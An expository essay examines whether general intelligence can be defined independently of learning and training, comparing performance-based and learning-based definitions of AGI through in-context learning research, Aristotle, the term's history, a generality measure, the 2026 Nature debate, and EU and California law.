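# Whether general intelligence can be defined independently of learning and training

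## Capability, learning and training: three questions in one

General intelligence is competence across many different kinds of task. Psychologists use the term for people. Researchers in artificial intelligence use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine with something comparable, and contrast it with "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess or only diagnoses diseases. Neither "general intelligence" nor "AGI" has an agreed definition, and one long-running disagreement is about learning. A *performance definition* is based on the range and level of tasks a system can do, while a *learning definition* is based on how well it acquires new abilities.

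Learning and training are different things, so whether a definition of general intelligence may leave out learning is a separate question from whether it may leave out training. Both questions concern what general intelligence is, while a third concerns how anyone could tell that a system has it.

### What the three words mean

A *capability* is something that a system would reliably do, under stated conditions, if someone set it the task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, separates what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A grandmaster who refuses every game still has the capability to play. Changing the conditions can change what a system is able to do. Many AI systems now run inside a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.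 Burnell and colleagues concede that testing the whole system makes the model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

A system *learns* when its own experience improves what it does, whether the improvement is lasting or temporary and whatever the mechanism. According to *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Barron and colleagues collected 58 competing definitions and reduced them to the processing of information from experience to update a system's properties. Nearly everyone agrees that learning requires experience. *Learning in Plants*, a paper on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, excludes changes that come from development, fatigue or the daily cycle. By the same reasoning, a program does not learn when a programmer rewrites it.

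Other parts of the definition are more contestable. *Learning in Plants* also treats persistence as common to all definitions of learning, so a temporary change does not count. That rule would settle by stipulation whether a language model can learn from a conversation it will not remember, which is a poor way to settle the question. The paper *Learning* distinguishes functional definitions, where the product of learning is a change in behaviour, from structural ones, where it is a change inside the system. A functional definition suits the present purpose because it applies to systems whose insides nobody understands. *Machine Psychology* defines learning purely functionally, as a change in behaviour due to regularities in the environment. That definition counts picking up bad habits as learning, which a definition requiring "improvement" excludes.

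*Training* is a process that someone runs from outside, before a system goes into use, to set the system's parameters from data or reward. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output for each input, and reward is a score for its behaviour. Usually, the network produces an output, a formula measures the error, and a procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps many times. Machine-learning researchers often call this process "learning". *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) calls it learning "in the traditional sense", and a robotics paper, *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), calls it "in-weights learning". The usage is reasonable because a network normally does improve through its training data, but "learning"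 and "training" are no longer interchangeable once training stops.

A pocket calculator can divide any two numbers that fit on its display, so it has a capability, but nobody trained it and it doesn't improve with use. If developers train a network to sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspect and then freeze its parameters, the network has a capability and a history of training, but it no longer learns. Training doesn't always produce a capability. If the developers had instead trained the same network on randomly assigned labels, it would do no better than chance on new photographs.

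Learning can also happen without training. A programmer can hand-code a short program that tries two levers, records the reward from each, and then pulls the better one. The program learns, although no training process set any of its parameters. Before its first pull, it has no capability to pick the better lever.

Large language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, are capable of *in-context learning*. This means they can improve using material in their current input while their parameters stay unchanged. For example, given a list of invented words with their invented plurals, and then one more word, such a model can often supply the missing plural by the same rule. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 as the ability to infer and perform a new task from the context alone, using knowledge from earlier training. *Nested Learning*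 (2025) widens it to any model that adapts to and learns from a given context. A textbook passage in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), aptly headed "Learning, not Training", describes the drawback as a kind of long-term memory loss, because the improvement is lost once the input is removed. *Continual learning* further requires that a model keep learning during use and retain what it learned afterwards.

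Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, questioned whether in-context learning is really learning. They modelled the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks and proved that a model can then pick up those tasks efficiently from examples in its input. They concluded that in this setting the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it. An experiment by Min and colleagues, cited in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, supports this view. When they randomised the answers in the examples for certain text tasks, performance barely changed, which suggests that the model was learning little from the answers.

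Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the opposite observation, that models can pick up patterns from a prompt even where the training data did not contain them. They offer a mechanism. A language model consists largely of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer, which mixes information from across the input, and then a small network with weights $W$. Write $T_W(C, x)$ for what a block outputs at the query $x$ when the context $C$ comes before it. Their result is that

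$$T_W(C, x) = T_{W + \Delta W(C)}(x),$$

where $\Delta W(C)$ is a small (in the technical term, low-rank) change that depends on the context. Reading the examples has the same effect on the output as adjusting the weights and then never showing the examples, although the stored weights do not move. This explains how a model with fixed parameters can behave like one with altered parameters. It does not measure how much of the resulting ability was there beforehand, which is what bothered Wies and colleagues. On the definition of learning above, in-context learning qualifies either way, since the model does better because of what it has just read. Someone who wants "learning" to mean acquiring an ability from scratch will have to say so, and will then find that a good deal of human learning is in doubt too.

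### Aristotle on knowing grammar

The distinction between having an ability and being able to acquire it is much older than computers. In *On the Soul* (*De Anima*, Book II, chapter 5), Aristotle observed that people call someone "a knower" in three senses. Any human being is a knower because humans are the kind of creature that comes to know things. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because he can use his knowledge at will unless something external prevents him. Someone who is currently recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the full sense.

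Aristotle was interested in how a person gets from each condition to the next. Learning grammar takes instruction and alters the learner through repeated changes from one state to its opposite. Using the knowledge is a different kind of change, if it is an alteration at all; he thought it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he builds a house. Bowin, in *Aristotle on ‘First Transitions’ in De Anima II 5*, calls the move from being able to know something to knowing it a "first transition", and distinguishes it from the move from knowing to contemplating.

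In modern terms, the first transition is learning, the grammarian at rest has a capability, and recognising the A is a performance. The frozen mole-sorter switches between rest and use but never learns. A newborn child is in nearly the reverse position, because she can do little now but could come to do an enormous amount.

Writers have used "general intelligence" to mean both the ability to learn and the abilities a system already has. People never had to choose between these meanings in ordinary speech, because a healthy adult has plenty of both. The distinction is also relative to a subject. A grammarian who has never opened a medical book knows medicine only in the weak sense that a newborn does, which is that he could learn it. A machine can have a great deal of one kind of ability and hardly any of the other, so using the phrase for machines requires choosing between the meanings.

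### An ambiguity as old as the term

Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can serve in more or less any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition covers both learning and doing work, but Gubrud cared more about the work. He wrote that what matters is that such systems can replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. He also noted that such a machine could be copied without a twenty-year education. The copy would then have general knowledge that it had never acquired itself. Gubrud did not discuss this implication, since his subject was arms races.

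The term was then coined again independently around 2001, when Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a better title for a book he was calling "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel recalled that he thought the name lacked pizazz but used it because he had nothing better, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only later. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter released while the book still had its old title, defines general intelligence entirely in terms of learning, as the set of skills needed to acquire knowledge in any domain, or "the ability to learn anything".

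In their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) require both broad problem-solving ability and learning. They want systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. Their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, mixes these two requirements when it discusses the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. The program solved the Towers of Hanoi and some puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The chapter objects that these are "not really general problems" because "there is no learning involved". This is an odd objection to the problems, since the absence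 of learning is a fact about the program. A few lines later the chapter gives a different reason, that the program's rigidity limited the kinds of problems it could solve. Someone who cared only about performance could accept that reason without considering learning.

In the same chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel write that intelligence "can only be achieved by a system that is capable of learning". "Achieved" is ambiguous, because learning may be the only way to acquire intelligence or it may be part of what intelligence is. A system that acquired intelligence by learning and then lost the ability to learn would still be intelligent on the first reading but not on the second. Pennachin and Goertzel also accept the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human being in a typed conversation, as a sufficient criterion of AGI. Together, the two statements imply that nothing incapable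 of learning could pass the test. That may be true, but it is a substantive claim about conversation that a definition cannot establish.

Confusion on this point extended beyond a small circle of AGI enthusiasts. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathered 71 definitions from dictionaries, expert bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. The counts below include any definition that contains a form of the word "learn" or "adapt", so "learned" and "adaptive" both qualify. The last column counts only forms of "learn".

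| Where the definition comes from | Definitions | "Learn" or "adapt" | "Learn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, encyclopedias, expert bodies | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 9 | 5 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 71 | 29 | 19 |

Of the 71 definitions, 42 contain neither word. This rule is crude and errs in both directions. It misses Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", which is almost purely a definition of learning, and Schank's remark that intelligence means getting better over time. Including definitions that describe acquisition or gain from experience in other words adds about eight, which brings the total that mention learning or adaptation to just over half. The rule also counts Stoddard, who wrote of activities marked by "adaptedness to goal", and Newell and Simon, who wrote of behaviour adaptive to the demands of the environment, though neither phrase implies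 learning. The sample is not random either, since it consists of definitions that two researchers happened to find. Still, the rows differ widely, with reference works for the general public nearly always mentioning learning or adaptation and specialists mostly not.

A few of the psychologists combined both of Aristotle's weaker senses in one sentence. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Colvin held that a person is intelligent insofar as he "has learned, or can learn" to adjust himself to his environment. Colvin's alternatives refer to past and future learning, so neither, taken strictly, covers someone who is already perfectly adjusted, never had to learn to be, and could not learn anything else.

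Legg and Hutter drew three common features from their collection of definitions, one of which is an agent's ability to adapt to different objectives and environments. But their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", mentions neither learning nor adaptation. They say both are implicit, because they enable an agent to succeed in many environments.

The two kinds of definition are easy to confuse partly because learning is itself something a system can do. A performance definition can include "learn an unfamiliar game from its rules" among its tasks, and Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, make learning one of ten cognitive faculties to test. But including learning in a list of abilities is not the same as defining intelligence by it, and a system that learns poorly might still be superb at the other nine.

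### The three questions

Answering one of the following questions does not settle the others. For instance, someone can hold that a system's past makes no difference to whether it is intelligent, but that nobody could find out whether it is intelligent without knowing that past.

The *origin question* is whether a system's general intelligence depends on how it came to be. If a factory built a copy of Gubrud's machine with all its knowledge, but the copy had never been trained, would it be less intelligent than the original?

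The *learning question* is whether a generally intelligent system must be able to learn new things. For example, a machine might be able to do every job that exists today but never be able to learn the rules of a card game invented tomorrow.

The *evidence question* is whether anyone can recognise general intelligence without knowing how the system was made. For example, a model might get full marks in a law examination when the examiners don't know whether its developers trained it on the answers.

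## Definitions by what a system can do

Performance definitions consider only the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them, so two systems with the same abilities are equally intelligent, however each came about. These definitions disagree on whether general intelligence requires learning, and some also leave it unclear how to check whether a system qualifies.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as physical build or family wealth. The definition does not require a system to have a particular history, to be able to learn, or to be general. McCarthy said that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of different kinds and degrees.

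Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defined "general intelligent action" in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) as action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They used the term to state their hypothesis that a "physical symbol system" (roughly, a machine that stores and rearranges symbols) has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. If the definition had required symbols, the claim that they are necessary would have been true by definition and not worth testing.

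The same reasoning applies to training. The claim that only trained systems will ever be generally intelligent is an interesting prediction, but a definition that required training would make it trivially true. This seems to be the best reason to leave a system's origins out of the definition, and it doesn't depend on any view about whether machines think.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in the system's preferences. Yudkowsky measured it by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the system has exerted $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of optimization. "Cross-domain" excludes bees and beavers, because bees build hives and beavers build dams,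 but neither can build both. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which took an enormous amount of time to produce eyes and wings.

Yudkowsky's formula doesn't mention learning, but his illustration of it involves learning, since his human watches the bee and the beaver and then builds a dam with a honeycomb structure. To define intelligence by performance, "efficient" must also refer only to the resources a system uses while acting, which makes its past irrelevant. If the computation that went into training counted too, a trained machine and an accidental duplicate of it would have different degrees of intelligence while behaving identically.

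OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Which tasks count depends on the economy, so an unchanged system could meet the definition one year and fail it ten years later if people had moved into jobs it couldn't do.

The most explicit performance definition is in *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their first principle is to judge capabilities, not processes, so a system need not think or understand as humans do, or be conscious. Another is that a system qualifies if it could do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", for systems equal to or somewhat better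 than an unskilled person. *Levels of AGI* places the ChatGPT of 2023 there.

Morris and colleagues class the ability to learn new tasks as "metacognitive", alongside knowing when to ask a human for help, and they call such abilities key prerequisites for generality. On their account, how a system was trained doesn't affect whether it is an AGI, but an AGI must be able to learn new tasks. These claims are consistent because an examiner can watch a system learn a new task without knowing how it was trained.

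### Generality apart from the total score

All these definitions require a wide range of tasks, but a total score over many tasks is a poor measure of range. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a remedy, arguing that "general intelligence" conflates two quantities, how much difficulty a system can handle and how evenly it handles it. They called the first quantity "capability", a word used elsewhere for a particular thing that a system can do. On their account, a system is fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails only beyond it.

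A test could have 100 tasks, with five numerical and five verbal tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. Two systems could both score 50 on it. System A solves every task in the five easiest levels and none above them, while System B solves every numerical task and no verbal task.

Let $\psi(h)$ be the proportion of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves, with $h$ running from 0 to 10 so that each level takes up one unit. The capability score $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, and a second quantity $M$ gives more weight to successes at higher difficulty:

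$$\Psi = \int_0^{10} \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad M = \int_0^{10} h\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

For a given $\Psi$, $M$ is smallest when all the successes are packed in at the easy end, in which case $2M = \Psi^2$. The "spread" measures how far a system departs from that arrangement, and generality is its reciprocal:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}.$$

| | Score | $\Psi$ | $M$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $\Gamma$ |
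|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| System B | 50 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |

A third system that solved only the 50 hardest tasks would have the same score and a spread of about 7.1, the worst possible. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare tests with different difficulty scales. A gets 1, B gets 0 and the third system gets −1.

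Someone who knows A's capability score and a task's difficulty can predict whether A will succeed, but for B they also need to know what kind of task it is. This doesn't make A the better system, because B can solve numerical problems that are far too difficult for A and is the better choice for them.

In real data, high capability does not always come with high generality. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes of varying difficulty, their capability and normalised generality had a correlation of only 0.03. Another test asked 48 people and 12 computer programs to continue or complete series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic progressions, scored high on capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that suited this method and failed easier ones that did not.

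Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are neutral on whether general intelligence should be defined independently of learning. They say testers can use their measure to assess either the skills a system already has, however it acquired them, or how well it learns new ones under controlled conditions.

Their measure depends on how the tester ranks tasks by difficulty. When they applied it to 419 programs for sorting 150 iris flowers into three species, the most general program was a type of decision tree under one ranking and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, under another. The measure also doesn't show whether the test covers a broad range of tasks, so someone still has to decide which tasks to include. If a test contains only sums, a calculator that handles every sum up to eight digits and none beyond will get a perfect generality score.

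### Endless lists and bundles of skills

Defining general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do is a problem because no list of tasks is ever complete. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) press this point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, although they accept a performance definition themselves. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the broader the range of goals and environments. But there are countless goals and environments, and they think any way of sorting and weighting them would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, would give it a very different number. In their view, using human tasks as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it favours what one species happens to be good at and neglects abilities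 humans lack, such as detecting electrical fields in water or dodging softballs while hovering.

If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any weighting that gives every task some weight. The weights matter only when each system beats the other at something. So a performance definition can still rank a human above a thermostat, but it can't give a single ranking of humans and language models, because each does many things better than the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this and treat general intelligence as a matter of degree along a great many dimensions. Their objection makes any exact threshold for "AGI" a matter of choice, but it doesn't rule out performance definitions.

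The list of tasks also keeps growing, because people invent new ones. If a definition covers future tasks as well as current ones, a system that cannot learn must be able to do all of them from the start. Such a definition may therefore require learning in practice, even if it never mentions it.

The other standard objection is that a bundle of narrow skills would meet the definition. Suppose a company builds 10,000 separate programs, one for each task on the list, plus another that sends each request to the right program. Most people would hesitate to call this bundle generally intelligent, even though it can do everything on the list. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet made a related complaint that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without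 gaining any general ability to reason.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence with little reference to psychology, which has its own definition. Psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they explain this pattern with a common factor, *g*. But *g* does not help define the bundle of abilities, because it describes how scores vary across a population, and some members of that population could still be extreme specialists.

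Defenders of performance definitions have a better reply, which is that some tasks need several skills at once. With 10,000 skills, there are nearly 50 million pairs. Explaining a tax bill to an anxious relative who speaks another language takes at least three skills, and a switchboard that picks one program per request will fail at it. A switchboard that could combine programs sensibly across millions of unplanned cases would be doing the sort of thing people had in mind when they asked for general intelligence.

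But if the bundle has no gaps, even for combinations of tasks, the only remaining objection is to how it works inside, which a performance definition deliberately ignores. Humans might not meet a stricter definition either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. The bundle objection is strong against short, fixed lists of tasks, but it weakens as the range of tasks grows.

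### The argument that it has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, applied a performance definition to current AI systems and concluded that some of them are already generally intelligent. They are two philosophers, a machine-learning theorist and a linguist, and they published their argument as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

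1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and paradigm cases show how much is sufficient.
2. Individual humans are paradigm cases.
3. Whatever individual humans lack cannot be a requirement.
4. A body and autonomy are not requirements either.
5. People recognise general intelligence in each other from behaviour, and the same standard should apply to machines.
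6. Large language models behave in ways that people would accept as sufficient evidence in a human.
7. So these models have general intelligence.

Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. The definition uses paradigm cases so that nobody has to list the required domains or set a threshold. People agree that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, but Chen and colleagues concede that any exact boundary would be arbitrary.

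Johnson, who described the paper for the University of California, lists four features that Chen and colleagues do not require of general intelligence. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes. It need not cover everything, since no person has mastered every field. It need not work as human minds do, and it need not exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. The first two follow from taking individual humans as the standard. The third needs a separate argument, because individual humans do have minds that work this way. Chen and colleagues supply one by calling intelligence a functional property that different materials can realise. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their whole claim to this view, which philosophers call functionalism.

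They argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, would be intelligent. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing a disembodied alien that communicates by radio and Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is roughly passing a Turing test. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans have made. In their judgement, the best language models have reached the first two. They also respond to the objection that models need far more data than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten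 years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year.

#### Objections to the definition

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three objections to the first premise. He says the definition is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that needs intelligence. He says it is too broad, because it counts calculators and chess programs as narrow intelligences when critics think they only mimic intelligence. Finally, he says it misses the essence of intelligence, which is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language follows from intelligence.

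The circularity in Chen and colleagues' definition is easy to repair, since they name the domains and could drop the word "cognitive". The point about essence is more serious. Feser notes that immaturity or brain damage can prevent someone from doing mathematics without removing their intelligence. But as a commenter on his post pointed out, injury can also prevent abstract reasoning, so the example doesn't show whether mathematical ability or abstract reasoning is the essence of intelligence.

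Feser's deeper reason for rejecting machine intelligence is that designers build computers to simulate it. He compares this to stage magicians simulating magic, which doesn't become real when the trick improves. This would make a system's design decisive, whatever the system could do. But some simulations are also instances of what they simulate. A machine built merely to imitate a clerk doing sums still gets the sums right. Feser needs an argument that reasoning is more like magic than like addition, and he looks for one in John Searle's claim that programs respond only to the form of symbols, not to their meaning. That claim is about understanding in general and would count against any computer, whether or not it was trained or could learn.

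In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues start from a human standard and then drop it. They begin by requiring a system to manage nearly every cognitive task that people can manage, but later call it anthropocentric to require abilities that involve moving a body. Story argued that if motor control is one of the human cognitive tasks, the alien in their example, which uses radio, might be intelligent without having AGI as they define it. If they reply that motor control isn't cognitive, they need a definition of "cognitive" after all.

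Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the same post, questioned whether humans are paradigm cases of *general* intelligence. He accepts that humans are more general than thermostats and bacteria, but thinks humans, some animals, corporations and some neural networks simply have different ranges. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post, reaches a similar conclusion: human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in *Nature* is partly yes and partly no. Chen and colleagues mention the view that nothing has general intelligence and set it aside. Easwaran's milder view is harder to set aside because it is consistent with everything they say about what the models can do.

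#### Objections to the oracle

Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, thought the oracle example made an assertion without arguing for it. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) gave a reason for thinking so. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a system with general competence has to work out for itself what is worth doing. If it waits for instructions, whoever gives them is supplying the general intelligence.

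Someone replied there that models already set subgoals while solving problems, and that companies, for safety, keep them from forming their own goals. Another defence of the oracle doesn't depend on any particular technology. Someone can ask the oracle what is worth doing. If it answers well, it has the judgement that the objector says it lacks, and is missing only the initiative to act. Initiative is a propensity and not a capability, so including it in general intelligence adds a different kind of requirement.

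An oracle with an accurate answer to every question would never need to learn anything, but Chen and colleagues would still call it intelligent. No actual language model has all those answers.

#### Objections to judging by behaviour

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised an old counterexample to the definition on Daily Nous, a gigantic lookup table that stores a good reply to every possible input. He also objected to the standard of evidence, arguing that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which has to use everything one knows. A quick glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit. Similarly, he said, it is relevant that engineers built a language model and that it never grew up or went to school. He would be more willing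 to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it presumably evolved.

Chen and colleagues say that nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify that they understand, and that models exceed the evidence people usually demand of each other. Maudlin's point explains why that isn't enough. People accept a few minutes of sensible conversation from a stranger as evidence of understanding because they already know that the stranger has a human brain. Without that knowledge, the same conversation is weaker evidence, so a machine has to show more. This answers the evidence question well, but it leaves open how much more a machine has to show, and it doesn't show that origins are part of what general intelligence is. Only the lookup table could show that a definition by behaviour is wrong, and the table raises a problem about how a system works, which is not quite the same as how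 it came to be.

Feser rejects inference to the best explanation here. He says nobody needs to weigh hypotheses about whether a stage magician is doing real magic, because the magician's method settles the question. This comparison assumes the point in dispute unless his argument about symbols and meaning works on its own.

*Nature* also published a reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. It mainly disputes the inference from what the models have done to the conclusion that they have general intelligence. A longer version, which Marcus posted in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests, so models can score highly and still fail in real settings that differ only modestly from them. It also argues that similar behaviour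 can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a 2025 comparison, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, the humans tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts.

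These are good reasons to distrust a test score, but weaker reasons to distrust performance definitions, since each consists of a system doing badly at some further task. The models in the news study, for example, observably failed to withhold judgement when the evidence was poor. Marcus and his co-authors say that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into whether a system has "reliable generalization". But reliable generalisation is good performance across a wider set of cases, so they are really asking for better testing. Their claims about what models cannot do, such as long-horizon reasoning, concern the systems of early 2026, and newer systems could prove them wrong without anyone changing the definition.

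They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence in new situations. This is only partly right, because the term never had a single original meaning. Voss did define general intelligence by learning, but Gubrud, who used the phrase first, cared mainly about whether machines could replace people at work.

### Laws that mention training

Lawmakers have been more willing than philosophers to refer to a system's past. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that developers can build into a variety of other systems. To this performance definition it adds "including where" the model was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, meaning that it learned from raw data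 without human labels. The word "including" means that the Act treats such training as typical but doesn't require it.

Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that do one narrow job, however much computation their training used. Examples include models that play chess, model the weather, or only transcribe speech, even though a transcription model produces text. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

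California's SB 53 (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than $10^{26}$ operations. The first two conditions and the operations threshold concern how the model was made, so a system that was never trained cannot be a frontier model under SB 53.

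Counting training operations is useful to a regulator because developers have to budget for computation in advance, so they can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. Ability tests come later, and their results depend on the harness and on how hard the testers try. An operation count is also harder to dispute than a claim about generality. The Commission in effect treats training as evidence, taking a large amount of it as a sign that a model is probably general. Maudlin, by contrast, thinks that knowing engineers built a system should make people more doubtful that its behaviour shows intelligence. Both can be right, because the Commission is asking what a model can do and Maudlin is asking what produces that ability.

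However, a threshold on training misses systems that reach the same abilities with less training. Methods improve, so a later model may match an earlier one with a fraction of the computation, and a small model can acquire much of a large model's skill by learning from its answers. The European guidelines can still cover such a model through their exception for general models below the threshold, if someone notices what it can do. SB 53 has no such exception in its definition of a frontier model. A hand-written program that could do everything the best language models can would plainly meet the European test of generality and competence, but it would not even count as a foundation model under SB 53.

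## Definitions by how well a system learns

Under learning definitions, a system that cannot acquire new abilities isn't generally intelligent, however much it can already do, so the answer to the learning question is yes. A hand-written program that could do everything the best language models can would satisfy almost any performance definition, but under a learning definition it might have no intelligence at all, because its programmers did the thinking and the program only carries out the result. The answer to the origin question is less clear, because judging how well a system learns requires deciding when its learning began.

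### The solving and the solution

Suppose two students hand in the same correct proof, but one worked it out and the other copied it from a website. Only the first student showed any mathematical intelligence. Once somebody has solved a problem, anyone can store the solution, copy it, or build a machine that follows it blindly. If the solution can be used without any intelligence, the intelligence must have been in finding it.

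Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, distinguishes skills from the intelligence that acquires them. Xu uses this distinction to explain the "AI effect", people's habit of no longer calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Xu suggests that people realise in hindsight that the developers solved the problem and the machine never acquired any knowledge of it. Xu likewise regards a calculator's ability to divide as a skill rather than intelligence.

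A second argument starts from the variety of things humans can do. In Yudkowsky's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A human baby can build neither, but may grow up to design bridges or work in a field that didn't exist when she was born. Chimpanzees, close relatives with brains about a third the size of ours, have never come near algebra or metallurgy. The difference seems to be an ability to learn all sorts of things that evolution never prepared anyone for. It cannot be a set of inborn skills, since nobody is born knowing algebra. This ability to learn can reasonably be called "general intelligence".

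This also helps with two problems in performance definitions. Nobody has to complete the endless list of tasks, because the definition concerns what happens when a new task appears. It also gives a reason not to count the bundle of 10,000 narrow programs as generally intelligent, since together they don't help in acquiring the 10,001st skill.

The example of the two students doesn't quite show that learning is the essence of intelligence. A chess program that searches millions of moves can find good replies in positions nobody has seen before, but it plays no better after a thousand games than it did in the first, so it solves new problems without learning. Xu holds that a brute-force search program isn't intelligent, however hard the problems it solves. The argument from solving doesn't support that verdict, because the program does solve problems by searching. The argument only supports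 requiring a system to solve new problems, which a performance definition can do by including new problems in its test. The argument from human variety supports learning better, because people could only have reached algebra by keeping what they had learned from earlier problems.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In wording quoted by Xu, the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A doctor facing unfamiliar symptoms in an emergency has to work this way, because she doesn't know the illness and has no time to run every test. A calculator never has to, because its designers gave it a complete method for every sum it will have to do.

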